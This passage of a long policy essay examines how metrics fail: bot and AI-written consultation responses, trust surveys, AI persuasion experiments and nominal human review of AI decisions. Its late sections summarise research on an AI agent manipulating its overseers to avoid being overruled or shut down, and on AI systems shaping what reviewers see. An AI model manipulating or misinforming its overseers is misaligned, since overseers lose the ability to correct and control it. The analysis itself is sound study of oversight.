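| None | 79.6% | 18.0% |
| 10% | 60% | 38% |
| 20% | 48% | 50% |
| 50% | 30% | 69% |
| All | 19% | 81% |

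If officials had missed about a fifth of the automated responses, a large majority in favour of restrictions would have turned into a narrow lead for the opponents. The published result could still contain a few automated responses, since officials excluded only the clear cases.

News reports in October 2026 often described the programs as AI, after researchers at the universities of Edinburgh and Bath analysed the episode in the journal *Tobacco Control*. The published details show automation, but not that anyone used generative AI. The government's account mentions only "automated programmes". TRT Haber's *Yapay zeka botları İngiltere'deki elektronik sigara yasağı anketini manipüle etmeye çalıştı*, a Turkish news report on the analysis, says the automated responses consisted entirely of multiple-choice answers, which a simple script could have submitted. The programs apparently left the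 form's 27 boxes for written comments empty, although a language model would have been most useful there.

Tobacco Reporter's *Study Says AI Bots Flooded UK Tobacco and Vape Consultation* (2026) reports that the researchers thought the number and consistency of the responses suggested a coordinated campaign, but they couldn't establish who organized it or exactly what it was meant to achieve. They considered it the first documented case of large-scale automated interference in a formal UK consultation on public health. The government had published the basic figures more than two years earlier.

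A modern AI system could avoid most of the mistakes that gave these programs away by filling in the form in the expected order, varying its answers, and writing a different comment each time. It would still need many internet addresses and a plausible pace, but an organized campaign could manage both. The UK officials' diligence is encouraging, but the case gives much less reassurance that the same checks would work well today. IBTimes UK also reports that the researchers are concerned about local councils and other bodies that may have no specialist screening.

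The case also shows how a participation target could weaken the incentive to check responses. The department's screening cut the number of responses by three quarters. If ministers had rewarded officials for getting more people to respond, the automated entries would have looked like a success, and officials would have had a reason not to examine them closely. The UK published both the original and the corrected totals, which showed the size of the problem.

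However, outsiders would have found it difficult to repeat the check. *The UK Tobacco and Vapes Bill (2023/4)*, a study of how the industry argued against the law, analysed consultation responses from 12 organizations. The researchers got these from a journalist, who had made a freedom of information request for the responses of 13 named organizations. The request was deliberately small, to reduce the risk that the department would refuse it because of the cost.

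### Who answers a consultation

Even without fake responses, the real people who respond may not be representative of the population. In the UK consultation, people aged 45 to 54 made up 24% of individual respondents but 13% of the population. People aged 75 or over made up 2.4% of respondents but 8.7% of the population. Only 248 respondents, fewer than 1%, were under 18, although much of the consultation was about vaping by children.

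This affected at least one result. The government asked whether higher prices would reduce the number of young people who vape. Overall, 50% of respondents thought they wouldn't and 42% that they would. But among those aged 13 to 17, more than 70% thought higher prices would make a difference. There were too few to change the total, and those who chose to respond may not have been typical teenagers. Still, they probably knew more about the question than most of the adults who disagreed with them.

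Multiple-choice answers can mislead even when they come from real people who have thought about the question. The government asked whether shops would need new warning notices if the law on tobacco sales changed, and 72% agreed. Some of them added that they opposed the change and meant only that it would require new notices. Without their written comments, a reader could have mistaken their answers for support for the change.

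Officials didn't necessarily read every written comment either. Software grouped individuals' comments by the words they had in common, and at least two officials then reviewed each group of words with a sample of quotations. This is a reasonable way to handle tens of thousands of comments, but it means a large number of AI-written comments could influence which themes officials notice as well as the percentages.

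The UK government didn't treat its consultation on vaping as a vote. Most respondents doubted that higher prices would reduce youth vaping, but the government thought there was a strong case for making vapes less affordable. Because of a treaty obligation, it also excluded the views of people with declared links to the tobacco industry when it made policy, though it summarized their responses. Handling responses this way limits how much anyone can gain from flooding a consultation, although a misleading percentage can still end up in newspapers and speeches.

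### Real people and borrowed arguments

In 2026, a campaign by the tobacco company Philip Morris used generative AI to write comments for customers to send to the European Commission, which had invited comments on the stricter rules the EU was preparing for products such as vapes and heated tobacco. DutchNews' *Philip Morris used AI to generate public opposition to EU rules* describes posters in tobacco shops with the slogan "Your Voice Your Choice" and a code for customers to scan. The code opened a tool that asked multiple-choice questions and then offered to write a first-person comment, which the customer could send to the Commission. People in the Netherlands did this more than 700 times.

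The Dutch broadcaster NOS and the journalism platform Pointer ran about 65,000 responses from 15 countries through Pangram, a program that estimates whether AI wrote a text. It flagged about 30% of them, and 71% of those from the Netherlands. These percentages don't show how many responses came from the Philip Morris tool, because detectors make mistakes and some people may have used an ordinary chatbot to improve or translate their writing. The evidence about the tool is more useful because it shows how the text came about.

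The tool didn't treat both sides equally. *Philip Morris used AI to flood the European tobacco consultation*, an article by the French anti-tobacco group Génération Sans Tabac, reports that users could choose among eleven "important aspects" of the issue, only one of which supported stricter rules. In at least 50 cases, the tool added arguments against regulation that the user hadn't selected. *Motie van het lid Synhaeve c.s* (Synhaeve, 2026), a motion in the Dutch parliament, warned that such tools turn citizens into a channel for the industry's commercial position on a large scale. It also named British American Tobacco as the user of a similar tool.

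Philip Morris called the campaign a legitimate contribution to the democratic process and denied steering the responses. It said it had used standard AI settings to make the texts readable. It also accused anti-tobacco lobbyists of trying to discredit opinions they disliked (Torbidoni, 2026). The defence has some merit. Many people find it hard to write to a government, and the company's customers have a real interest in the rules. A tool that helped them explain their own views could make a consultation more representative.

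But the comments reached the Commission as separate first-person opinions, although a company had chosen most of the arguments on offer. Ordinary form letters are easier to interpret, because an official who receives 700 identical letters can see that they contain one argument with 700 supporters. AI can express the same argument in 700 different ways, making it look as if 700 people arrived at it independently. Even if the number of responses is accurate, the variety that officials value in a consultation is false.

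The people who sent these comments were real and had agreed to send them, as with the one-tap forms in the imaginary city. Identity checks would therefore have stopped the UK programs but not this campaign. Stricter checks would also discourage some genuine respondents, perhaps including the older people who already respond least.

The Dutch advertising standards body later reprimanded Philip Morris, partly because the company had paid for and owned the text generator, according to DutchNews' *Philip Morris rebuked over AI campaign against EU tobacco rules*. The body also found that the comments portrayed the company's products positively and therefore broke the ban on tobacco advertising. These grounds have little to do with democracy, and a property developer or software company that ran the same kind of campaign wouldn't face a comparable ban.

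Governments also have to be careful about dismissing responses they suspect. The Commission received a surge of comments on a separate proposal, to raise tobacco taxes. Tobacco Reporter's *EU Suspects ‘Coordinated’ Interference in Tobacco Tax Feedback* describes thousands of mostly anonymous responses that repeated industry arguments and arrived in the final hours. Officials also believed that someone had falsely attributed some submissions to health experts. An opinion article in The Critic disputed the accusation of coordinated interference, arguing that 18,480 responses were not many for a tax that would affect tens of millions of people, and that an EU consultation on daylight saving time had received 4.6 million in 2018 without any conspiracy.

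The article is right that a large number of responses doesn't prove manipulation. The Philip Morris consultation drew about 80,000 responses, while 97% of EU consultations get fewer than 1,000, but people may care more about vapes than about most EU proposals. Greater interest doesn't explain the timing or the apparent impersonation of experts, which are better evidence of manipulation than the total.

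The Commission said it would take AI campaigns into account when it weighed the responses to the Philip Morris consultation. That seems sensible, but it lets officials decide whose opinions to discount, and these officials had proposed the rules that the suspicious responses opposed. The World Bank faced a similar problem when Djankov left out some of Azerbaijan's reforms because he suspected its government of influencing the data. The UK's exclusions were easier to defend because officials described the technical signs they had used, and those signs didn't depend on which side a response took. Officials have no such test for whether a real person's AI-written comment reflects that person's own opinion.

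## Raising measured trust or becoming trustworthy

Surveys seem to avoid the problems of petitions and consultations, because researchers approach a sample of people and ask them all the same question. Governments and international organizations use surveys to measure trust in institutions, and officials usually welcome a higher score. But whether more trust is good for citizens depends on whether the institution deserves it.

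Trust is an attitude that citizens have, while trustworthiness is a quality of the institution. *Warranted trust* is trust that matches how reliable, competent and honest the institution is. People can trust a careless office too much and accept its mistakes without checking, or trust a careful office too little and waste time on checks or never apply for a benefit they should get. A survey that only adds up trust counts misplaced trust in a careless office as a good result and justified distrust of it as a bad one.

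### Two offices

Suppose the imaginary city has a benefits office and a housing office that each handle 1,000 cases a year. The benefits office decides 90% of its cases correctly, and the housing office decides 50% correctly. Seventy percent of residents trust the benefits office, and 40% trust the housing office. Residents who trust an office accept its decision, and the others take theirs to an independent adviser, who finds every error. The benefits office makes 100 errors, of which 70 affect people who trust it. The housing office makes 500, of which 200 affect people who trust it. In total, 270 errors go unnoticed.

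The city then tells an AI system to raise average trust, and the system sends residents messages until 80% of them trust each office. Average trust rises from 55% to 80%, but the 30-point difference between the offices, which residents could use to judge where to be careful, is gone. Neither office has changed how it works, and 480 errors a year now go unnoticed.

| Situation | Trust in benefits office | Trust in housing office | Average trust | Unnoticed errors |
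|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 70% | 40% | 55% | 270 |
| Persuasion campaign | 80% | 80% | 80% | 480 |
| Housing office becomes as reliable as the benefits office | 80% | 80% | 80% | 160 |
| Residents learn how reliable each office is | 95% | 15% | 55% | 170 |

The campaign and the real reform produce the same survey results, but the campaign leaves three times as many errors unnoticed. Telling residents how reliable each office is would prevent 100 unnoticed errors without changing average trust, so a city that rewarded staff for the average would have no reason to do it.

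The example ignores the cost of checking. The campaign cuts the number of visits to the adviser from 900 to 400, and if visits were expensive and errors trivial, residents might be better off. But the trust scores can't show whether they are. To find out, someone has to measure each office's reliability separately, for instance by deciding a random sample of cases again, and then see whether people trust the more reliable office more. This is feasible for benefit claims but much harder for a national government, because nobody can mark most of its important decisions as right or wrong.

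### How the OECD measures trust

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich democracies, has surveyed trust in public institutions since 2021. The latest results (OECD, 2026) cover 33 member countries and five candidates for membership. There were 76,927 valid responses, usually about 2,000 per country. Nearly all came from online surveys in 2025.

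Respondents rate how much they trust the national government from 0 (not at all) to 10 (completely). The OECD counts answers from 6 to 10 as high or moderately high trust, 5 as neutral, and 0 to 4 as low or no trust. The OECD chapter *Drivers of trust over time* (2026) reports that an average of 40% of people in member countries had high or moderately high trust, 43% had low or no trust, and 15% were neutral. In the 29 countries that also took part in 2023, the share with high or moderately high trust barely changed, from 40.0% to 40.7%.

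The cut-off would matter if a government made the 40% figure a target. Moving a third of the neutral group from 5 to 6 would raise the figure to 45% but raise the average rating by only 0.05 points. Moving someone from 0 to 4 would not change the figure. An AI system optimizing for it would therefore target people who answer 5 and ignore the most distrustful, much as Chinese cities had most to gain from days just over the blue-sky limit.

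It is also unclear how closely the score follows what governments do. In Greece it fell from 32% in 2023 to 24% in 2025 (ot.gr, 2026). Yet the OECD reports that unemployment fell from 16% in 2020 to 8.5% in 2025 and that officials processed new pensions much faster than before. The OECD suggests that trust may lag behind improvements, especially after a deep crisis. An older survey, which asked a different question, found that over half of Greeks tended to trust their government in 2004, the year of the Athens Olympics, but only 7% did in 2012, at the worst point of the depression. The reliability of Greek officials probably changed much less over those years.

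South Korea's score moved the other way, from 37.2% to 51.0%, in a survey taken after a new government came to power. Segye Ilbo's *한국 정부 신뢰 OECD 6위… 9계단 뛰어올라 역대 최고* (2026), a Korean newspaper report, quotes the interior minister, who credited the new government's efforts to restore normal administration and communicate with the public. He may be right, but a single score can't separate the effect of those efforts from relief at a change of leaders. On a more specific question, only 47% of Koreans expected public bodies to use their personal data solely for legitimate purposes, which the newspaper connects with a series of large data leaks. Officials may learn more about where trust is warranted from specific questions like this one than from the overall score.

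Trust also varies with political loyalty. Across OECD countries, people who support the governing party are 26 points more likely to trust the national government than people who don't. The difference was still about 10 points after the OECD adjusted for other characteristics and for people's views of how the government works.

Trust is also lower among women, younger adults and people with less education, according to the OECD's *Trust steadies but people still do not feel heard* (2026). People who say they belong to a group that faces discrimination are 13 points less likely to trust the government than others. Most of that gap disappears in the adjusted comparison, partly because they have a worse opinion of how public institutions behave. If institutions do treat them worse, their distrust is warranted. If a government closed the gap with better messages but didn't improve how these people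 are treated, it would remove one of the few signs of the problem.

### Fear and missing respondents

A trust score can rise because an institution behaves better, because people learn more about how it behaves, or because someone persuades them to trust it. It can also rise without anyone becoming more trusting, if people become afraid to answer honestly or if different people answer the survey.

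Researchers can test whether fear leads people to overstate their trust by using a *list experiment*, which avoids asking anyone directly about the sensitive topic. Half of the respondents, chosen at random, see three harmless statements and say how many they agree with, but not which ones. The other half see the same three plus "I trust the national government". Suppose the first group agrees with 1.5 statements on average and the second with 2.1. The difference implies that about 60% of people trust the government. If 85% tell an interviewer that they trust it, perhaps a quarter of the population is hiding its real opinion.

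The method's secrecy makes its estimates less precise. If the number of statements people agree with has a standard deviation of 0.9, two groups of 1,000 give an estimate with a margin of error of about eight percentage points. Asking the same 2,000 people directly would give a margin of about two. The secrecy is also incomplete, because a respondent who agrees with none of the four statements reveals that they don't trust the government. Researchers therefore need to choose the harmless statements so that nearly everyone agrees with at least one. Frightened people may still inflate their count to be safe, which would make the method underestimate concealment. Others may miscount a longer list, so a gap between direct and indirect answers isn't always due to fear. The method only gives an estimate for a whole group, so it can't identify who is concealing what.

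Still, a comparison over time could be useful. If direct answers became more favourable while the list estimate stayed the same, a government would have reason to doubt that it had won anyone over. The same doubt applies to the satisfaction scores that callers give Chinese officials, because the callers may need the officials' help again.

Changes in who answers a survey can have equally large effects. Suppose 40% of people trust the government and everyone is equally likely to take part, so measured trust is also 40%. If distrustful people become half as likely to take part, measured trust will rise to 57%, though nobody has changed their mind.

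In most countries, the OECD's respondents came from online panels of people who had signed up for market research. Quotas matched the sample to the adult population in age, sex, education and region, with a looser quota for income. But quotas can't ensure that distrustful people join panels as readily as trusting people of the same age and education. If any resulting bias stays constant, the survey can still track changes in trust, even if it gets the level wrong. The bias would change if an AI system made government websites friendlier to people who already trusted the state and invited them to take surveys.

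### AI-written answers to election rumours

An experiment around the 2024 US presidential election shows that AI can raise trust by giving people accurate information, though the effect can be small. In *AI-Authored Prebunking Against Election Rumors*, Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues (2026) tested *prebunking*, which means refuting a false claim before people encounter it. They recruited 5,432 registered voters in the two weeks before the election. OpenAI's GPT-4o refuted rumours that non-citizens' votes were changing results, or that the electoral rolls were full of dead people. Most participants discussed the rumours with a chatbot, and about one in nine read an article instead. A control group received AI-written material on other election topics. Everyone then read published articles that made the false claims.

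People who received a refutation believed the rumours 0.32 points less than the control group did, on a scale from 0 to 10. Shortly after the election, the difference was still 0.20 points. Their confidence that the country's votes would be counted accurately was 0.16 points higher than the control group's, from a starting level of about 7. After the election, this difference had halved and was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero.

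Participants did not become significantly more confident about their own ballot or their county's count. This is a good sign, because the rumours concerned national and state results, and material that simply made people feel warmer about elections would probably have raised confidence at every level.

Donald Trump's victory had a much larger effect. Other things being equal, being a Republican was associated with slightly lower confidence in the national count before the election and much higher confidence afterwards. The shift was about one point, six times the initial effect of the refutations. Political scientists call this the *winner effect*. A ministry that launched a trust campaign just before its party won an election could easily credit the campaign with the resulting rise in trust.

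Linegar and colleagues note that there is little systematic evidence of significant fraud in recent American elections, so the refutations probably brought trust closer to what the system deserved. But the main results cover only false rumours. Participants also became less likely to believe rumours that their material hadn't mentioned, by about half a point. They may have become better at recognizing false claims, or just less willing to believe any accusation of fraud, even a true one. A test with accurate reports of counting errors could distinguish these explanations.

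### More persuasive and less accurate

In that experiment, researchers restricted the AI to material they had chosen. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) studied what happens when developers optimize for persuasion itself. In three experiments covering 707 political issues, 76,977 UK adults each talked with one of 19 language models, which tried to change their opinion. An AI model with web search then rated the accuracy of 466,769 claims, and its ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers on a subset.

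One method used a reward model to predict how far a reply would shift the participant's opinion. At each turn, the system wrote at least 12 possible replies and sent the one with the highest prediction, the same procedure as choosing the best-scoring outreach plan. With openly available models, this increased the change in opinion by 2.3 points on a 100-point scale. It also reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points.

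Instructions mattered more for accuracy. The most effective of eight persuasion strategies was to fill the conversation with facts and evidence. When a March 2025 version of GPT-4o followed it, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated that a system combining whatever persuaded best would make about 22 checkable claims per conversation, 29.7% of them inaccurate. The averages across all conditions were 5.6 claims and 16%. A participant would therefore hear six or seven inaccurate claims instead of about one, and roughly three times as many accurate ones.

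False claims don't seem to have caused the extra persuasion. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it made more false claims but did not persuade significantly more people. The number of claims seems to matter most, and models that make more claims also get more of them wrong. But persuasion and accuracy don't always move in opposite directions. Training models on earlier conversations that had persuaded people made their claims more accurate, without a clear change in persuasion.

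These experiments measured opinions on policy rather than trust in institutions, and the models are now more than a year old, so newer ones might make fewer mistakes. But the result shows how an administration could mislead residents without intending to. If officials asked only for messages that raise trust, the system might produce long lists of reassuring claims if those worked best, and some of the claims would be wrong. Part of the effect could also last. In the one experiment with a one-month follow-up, 36% to 42% of the change in opinion remained.

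### True messages chosen for their effect

Fact-checking would not be enough, because a system can mislead people with true statements. Suppose the city publishes one performance figure for each office every year and decides in advance which figure it will be. A reliable office gets a good figure 80% of the time and an unreliable one 20% of the time. A resident who has no idea whether an office is reliable starts at 50%. After seeing a good figure, the resident should put the chance at

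0.8 / (0.8 + 0.2) = 80%.

Now suppose an AI system has ten such figures for each office, all independent, and sends residents the best one. A reliable office almost always has at least one good figure. The chance that an unreliable office has at least one is

1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 89%.

A resident who knows how the system chose the figure should put the chance that the office is reliable at about 1 / (1 + 0.89), or 53%. The message is true but almost worthless as evidence. A resident who doesn't know about the other nine figures will raise their estimate to 80%, which is far too trusting.

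The two messages differ in what the city would have done if the facts had been bad. Under the first policy it would have published a bad figure, so a good figure is evidence that the facts are good, whereas under the second it would have found another way to reassure people. Similarly, an honest refutation of an election rumour is possible only when the rumour is false, but a message chosen purely because it raises trust could be sent whether or not the election was clean.

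Institutions should still pay attention to how people react to their messages. An office that has improved may need several attempts to explain the improvement clearly, and AI could help by testing which explanation people understand. But the test should measure whether people's beliefs become more accurate. In the two-office example, the city could ask residents how often each office makes mistakes and compare their answers with an audit. An explanation that lowered trust in the housing office could then count as a success if it brought residents' answers closer to the audit's findings.

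### Campbell's forecast about surveys

Campbell predicted campaigns and ballot-stuffing in opinion surveys because he thought American participants would soon have the right to know how officials would use their answers, to receive the results, and to use those results for their own political purposes. He also expected published results to influence later respondents, who might conform to earlier answers.

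Some of these pressures would lower the score. Campbell thought people might exaggerate their complaints, presumably because a service that looks bad may get more attention. A government that rewarded high trust could therefore give citizens a reason to report low trust. If they did, the survey would measure the balance between efforts to raise the score and efforts to lower it.

AI could make some of what Campbell predicted much cheaper. A campaign could coach thousands of people individually on how to answer. Software could also pose as online panel members, just as the automated programs in the UK vaping consultation posed as members of the public. A survey that visits randomly chosen households would be harder to flood with fake answers, but it costs more.

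Campbell still thought opinion surveys would be useful with suitable safeguards, which he wanted researchers to start developing before the problems became serious. He also suggested limiting surveys used for evaluation to questions about programmes, not the efficiency of the people who ran them, because staff and clients would sabotage research that threatened them. By that standard, asking people whether they trust the national government is risky, since the answer reflects directly on those in power.

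Politicians already use the OECD results to defend their records. Swissinfo's *High Swiss trust in government sparks little interest abroad* describes the launch of the 2026 report, where Spain's prime minister, Pedro Sánchez, highlighted rising confidence in his government. Patrick Gorman, an Australian assistant minister, argued that his government's 51% trust rating vindicated its ban on social media for minors. The survey question behind that rating doesn't mention social media. Fewer than half of Australians thought the political system gave people like them a say in what the government does.

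Governments also help run the survey by contributing money, commenting on new questions and suggesting improvements to how the OECD presents the results. There are good reasons for this, and the published figures include many that governments would rather not see, such as France's 22%. But the World Bank's rankings show that such involvement can become a problem once a score matters enough.

### Whether trust has to come first

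Defenders of trust campaigns can reply that some institutions can't perform well until people trust them. Police solve few crimes if nobody reports them, and a complaints office can't fix problems it never hears about. The OECD similarly argues that trusted governments find reforms easier and need less enforcement. On this view, a campaign that raises trust above what an institution currently deserves may help the institution improve enough to deserve it.

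In the two-office example, suppose the housing office makes mistakes partly because suspicious residents withhold documents. Before the campaign, its 50% error rate and 40% trust left 200 unnoticed errors in 1,000 cases. With trust at 80%, the added trust would have to halve the error rate to 25% just to bring unnoticed errors back to 200. Residents would then be only as well protected as before, although they would also save time on checks.

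That might happen if missing documents cause most of the errors. If the office is short of staff, trust won't help much and could make things worse by reducing the complaints that would have revealed the shortage. Surveys can't easily show which situation is more common. The OECD warns that trust and people's opinions of how government works probably influence each other, so a correlation between them doesn't establish which came first.

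The defenders may have a point about Greece. If services there have improved and trust hasn't caught up, some people may be avoiding offices that would now treat them well, and accurate publicity could help them. An institution that hasn't improved yet can ask for trust in smaller amounts. The housing office could invite residents to hand over their documents in one type of case, promise an independent review of every decision, and publish the error rate whatever it was. Residents would risk little, and after a year the city would know whether trust had made the office more reliable.

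## Counting human oversight of AI decisions

The housing office could easily produce records showing that it kept its promise of an independent review of every decision. If an AI system drafts the decisions and an employee signs each one, the log will show 100% human review, whether the employee studied the files or just clicked through them. *Nominal oversight* is human review that appears in the records but could not change the decision or detect an error. The office that needs to look careful usually also keeps the log, much as Chinese cities once submitted their own air quality readings.

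*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes three human roles. A person "in the loop" approves each decision, a person "on the loop" monitors the system and steps in on exceptions, and a person "over the loop" sets objectives and reviews overall performance. Counting signatures makes sense only for the person in the loop. If an office stopped signing every decision and studied the 500 most doubtful cases instead, its sign-off figure would fall sharply, but its residents might be better protected.

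### Four counts and their possible meanings

| Count | A high value could mean | A low value could mean |
|---|---|---|
| Share of decisions with a human sign-off | Staff check everything, or approve everything unread | Many decisions escape review, or staff concentrate on difficult cases |
| Override rate (share of AI decisions that reviewers change) | Reviewers catch many errors, or replace good decisions with worse ones | The system is accurate, or reviewers are inattentive or afraid to disagree |
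| Time per review | Staff read carefully, or leave files open during lunch | Cases are simple, or nobody reads them |
| Number of trained reviewers | The office has enough people to do the work, or many people took a short course | Reviewers are overworked, or there is little to review |

Suppose three offices each handle 10,000 decisions, and reviewers in each office change 100 of them. All three have an override rate of 1%.

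| Office | Errors by the AI system | Errors caught | Good decisions spoiled | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate system, careful reviewers | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Poor system, inattentive reviewers | 1,000 | 100 | 0 | 900 |
| Accurate system, reviewers who override at random | 100 | 1 | 99 | 198 |

A change in the override rate is also hard to interpret. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* cites research by Stevenson (2018) on judges in Kentucky, who adjusted to a risk-assessment tool's recommendations and then drifted back. The judges may have found faults in the tool or simply returned to old habits.

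Review time is more useful, because it sets an upper limit on how much a reviewer could have read. A reviewer who signs 1,800 decisions in six hours spends an average of 12 seconds on each. If reading a file properly takes five minutes, that reviewer can't have properly read more than 72 of them, or 4%. But a reviewer who spends five minutes on every file may still be thinking about something else. Making the "approve" button appear only after five minutes would also be an easy way to meet a target for review time.

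### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware that they may rely on it too much, and disregard or reverse its output. These duties do not apply yet. An amending law that entered into force in July 2026 moved their start dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

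The article describes what overseers should be able to do, which is closer to effective oversight than a count of signatures is. But it sets no minimum share of errors that they must catch, so an organization has to choose its own evidence that oversight works, and training records and sign-off logs are the easiest to produce.

Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, argues that oversight rules can make matters worse by legitimizing systems that people are unable to supervise. An agency might be unwilling to let faulty software decide who gets a benefit, but might use it if an official signs each decision. If the official can't detect the faults, the rule removes an objection to the software without removing the danger. A named official can also give citizens someone to appeal to, which is a benefit if the official can explain the decision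 and change it.

### Experiments on automation bias

Overseers rely on AI systems too much partly because of *automation bias*, the tendency to trust automated output and discount information that contradicts it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomized experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI system's suggestions in an annotation task. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if doing so took extra effort or if they viewed AI more favourably. An office could therefore lower its override rate without changing the AI system by requiring a written justification for every override but only a single click for every approval.

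Researchers measure automation bias in different ways. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), a study of parole decisions, used the rate at which participants agreed with the AI. This rate is 100% minus the override rate, so it has the same ambiguity, and someone who agrees with a correct recommendation isn't necessarily biased. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI advice in pathology, discusses a stricter measure that counts only cases in which a person first judged correctly and then changed their answer to follow wrong advice. If a reviewer gets 70 cases right when working alone, and abandons 21 of those answers after seeing wrong advice, the rate is 30%.

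The stricter measure requires recording the reviewer's judgment before they see the advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) describes an experiment that did this. People from the US Military Academy and the general public classified aircraft in ten scenarios, before and after receiving advice that the researchers had randomly made right or wrong. The researchers also varied whether the advice came from an AI or a human analyst, which can distinguish excessive trust in AI from excessive trust in any advice. Most offices show the AI's recommendation first, so they never learn what the reviewer would have decided alone.

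Even a measure of accuracy can miss a change in how people judge. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) examined how much evidence people needed before they said yes. Participants kept a strict threshold without AI recommendations, but the recommendations made them more lenient. Experts distinguished the cases better, but their thresholds also shifted.

In an invented test with equal numbers of sound and unsound decisions, a strict reviewer approves 69% of the sound decisions and 7% of the unsound ones, while a lenient reviewer approves 93% and 31%. Both are right 81% of the time. An office that replaced the strict reviewer with the lenient one would therefore see no change in accuracy, even though it would approve more than four times as many unsound decisions.

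### The Chancellor Trap

A reviewer can read a document attentively and still lack control if someone else chose what it says. *The Chancellor Trap* (Niu, 2026) compares AI systems that retrieve, summarize and draft documents with the officials who served China's emperors. An emperor had the formal right to decide but couldn't read all the reports from a large territory, so officials who controlled what reached him could govern without taking the throne.

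Niu describes three sources of power for people who served Chinese emperors. The first is the danger of disagreeing with them. In the Qin dynasty, the chancellor Zhao Gao presented a deer to the emperor and called it a horse. Some officials agreed, and Zhao later prosecuted those who had said it was a deer. After that, officials' agreement with Zhao showed only that they feared him. A low override rate is equally uninformative when staff are frightened. The second source is control over the order in which information arrives. Tang emperors used court eunuchs to carry urgent military documents, and the eunuchs gradually came to decide which reports the emperor saw first. The third is drafting, which Niu illustrates with the Ming dynasty. Approving a polished draft takes moments, but replacing it means going back to the records and starting again.

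AI systems can combine all three. Suppose the housing office's system condenses a 60-page file into one page and omits a doctor's letter. A trained officer studies the page for ten minutes and approves the decision. All four counts look good, but the officer could not have found the error from that page. Niu recommends logging which documents a system found but left out, and why. The office could also give a second officer the full file in a random sample of cases and count how often the decision changes.

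If the omission later causes harm, the officer may get the blame. Niu uses the researcher Madeline Elish's term "moral crumple zone" for a person who is held responsible for a system they hardly control. Organizations can then save money by automating the work and still point to a human signature.

Niu also looked for signs of this problem in data from ten advanced democracies between 2016 and 2024. Niu compared changes in each country's score on the United Nations index of online public services with whether the AI Incident Database, which collects publicly reported AI failures and controversies, recorded any incident there the following year. A rise of 0.1 in the index, which runs from 0 to 1, was associated with a fall of about 10 percentage points in the chance of a recorded incident. Niu suggests that highly digitized administrations may absorb failures internally, so that fewer become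 public.

The evidence for this link is weak. With ten countries, the 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of about 21 points to a rise of about one. The link was significant in a second statistical model, but that model could use only the six countries that had incidents in some years and none in others. Digitization had no clear link to the number of incidents per inhabitant. The incident database also includes failures by private companies, which a government's online services might not affect.

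A larger sample would not solve the main problem, which is that a government can have a clean record either because it prevents failures or because it hides them. Niu acknowledges this, citing Australia's Robodebt scheme, which used software to claim debts from welfare recipients, and the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. Both countries scored highly on digital government while the harm was growing. These cases show that a clean record can hide serious failures, but not how often this happens.

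### The Veto Variable

An AI system might also influence the people who oversee it. *The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026) considers a capable AI agent whose goal is human welfare. Destroying humanity would defeat that goal. But a few people, such as operators and regulators, can overrule the agent or switch it off, and the agent may expect to achieve more if they never do. Clark concludes that a welfare goal often wouldn't stop the agent from manipulating these people, because there are so few of them.

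The calculation assumes that the goal adds up everyone's welfare and that manipulation harms only the overseers. Let ρ be the overseers' share of the population, and μ the share of an overseer's own welfare that manipulation destroys, which is at most 1. Let N be the agent's net gain from manipulating them, as a fraction of everything the goal could achieve. The harm to the overseers deters the agent only if

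N ≤ μρ.

Clark assumes that about 20,000 people in AI companies and regulatory bodies oversee a system that serves 8.1 billion. Even if manipulation destroyed the overseers' entire welfare, total welfare would fall by only about one part in 400,000, and any larger gain would outweigh the loss. To deter a gain of one part in a thousand, at least eight million people would have to hold the veto. But in a town of 10,000 with 200 overseers, the harm could deter gains of up to 2%.

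The result depends heavily on its assumptions. If people are worse off whenever nobody can hold their rulers to account, then manipulating the overseers harms everyone, so it no longer matters that there are few of them. A goal that prohibited manipulation would also avoid the problem. Clark accepts that the argument therefore fails on every developed philosophical account that values the autonomy of the governed. He replies that developers tend to train systems on welfare as they can measure it, and autonomy is easy to leave out. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's result on omitted attributes supports that concern.

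The formula also treats the most the agent could achieve as equal to the whole population's welfare, which is a strange assumption for a housing system that could improve residents' lives only a little. Clark shows that the gain from manipulation is always smaller than the system's contribution to welfare. If a town's housing system could raise total welfare by at most 1%, and 2% of residents oversee it, the deterrent would work as long as manipulation destroyed at least half of an overseer's welfare.

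Clark's most questionable assumption is that the agent sees no value in correction. An agent that expects its overseers to catch some of its mistakes has a reason to keep their judgment intact. If F is the value of the corrections it would lose through manipulation, the condition becomes N ≤ μρ + F, and F doesn't shrink as the population grows. Corrections worth a thousandth of the goal would deter manipulation that gained the same amount. Clark conjectures that agents will typically ignore this value. He also doesn't claim that manipulation would benefit the agent, since detection and other drawbacks could make N zero or negative.

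The paper therefore gives a reason not to treat a benevolent goal as proof of safe oversight, but it gives no evidence that any existing system manipulates its reviewers. It also distinguishes between reviewers intervening less because the system has earned their trust and intervening less because it has distorted what they know. A fall in the override rate from 5% to 1% doesn't by itself show which of these happened.

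### High ratings for disempowering conversations

An office might ask reviewers or residents whether they are satisfied with the AI system's help. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, give a reason to be careful with such ratings. They used AI classifiers to search 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude, from one week in December 2025, for those that could lead users to hold false beliefs, adopt the AI's moral judgments in place of their own, or act in ways that didn't fit their values. In one hypothetical example, a person who cares about a forest asks an AI to draft a public comment on a plan to clear it. If the comment misstates the person's position, the government receives a response that doesn't represent their views.

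The most common severe risk, that of distorted beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Moderate or severe risks of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1% of those about software development.

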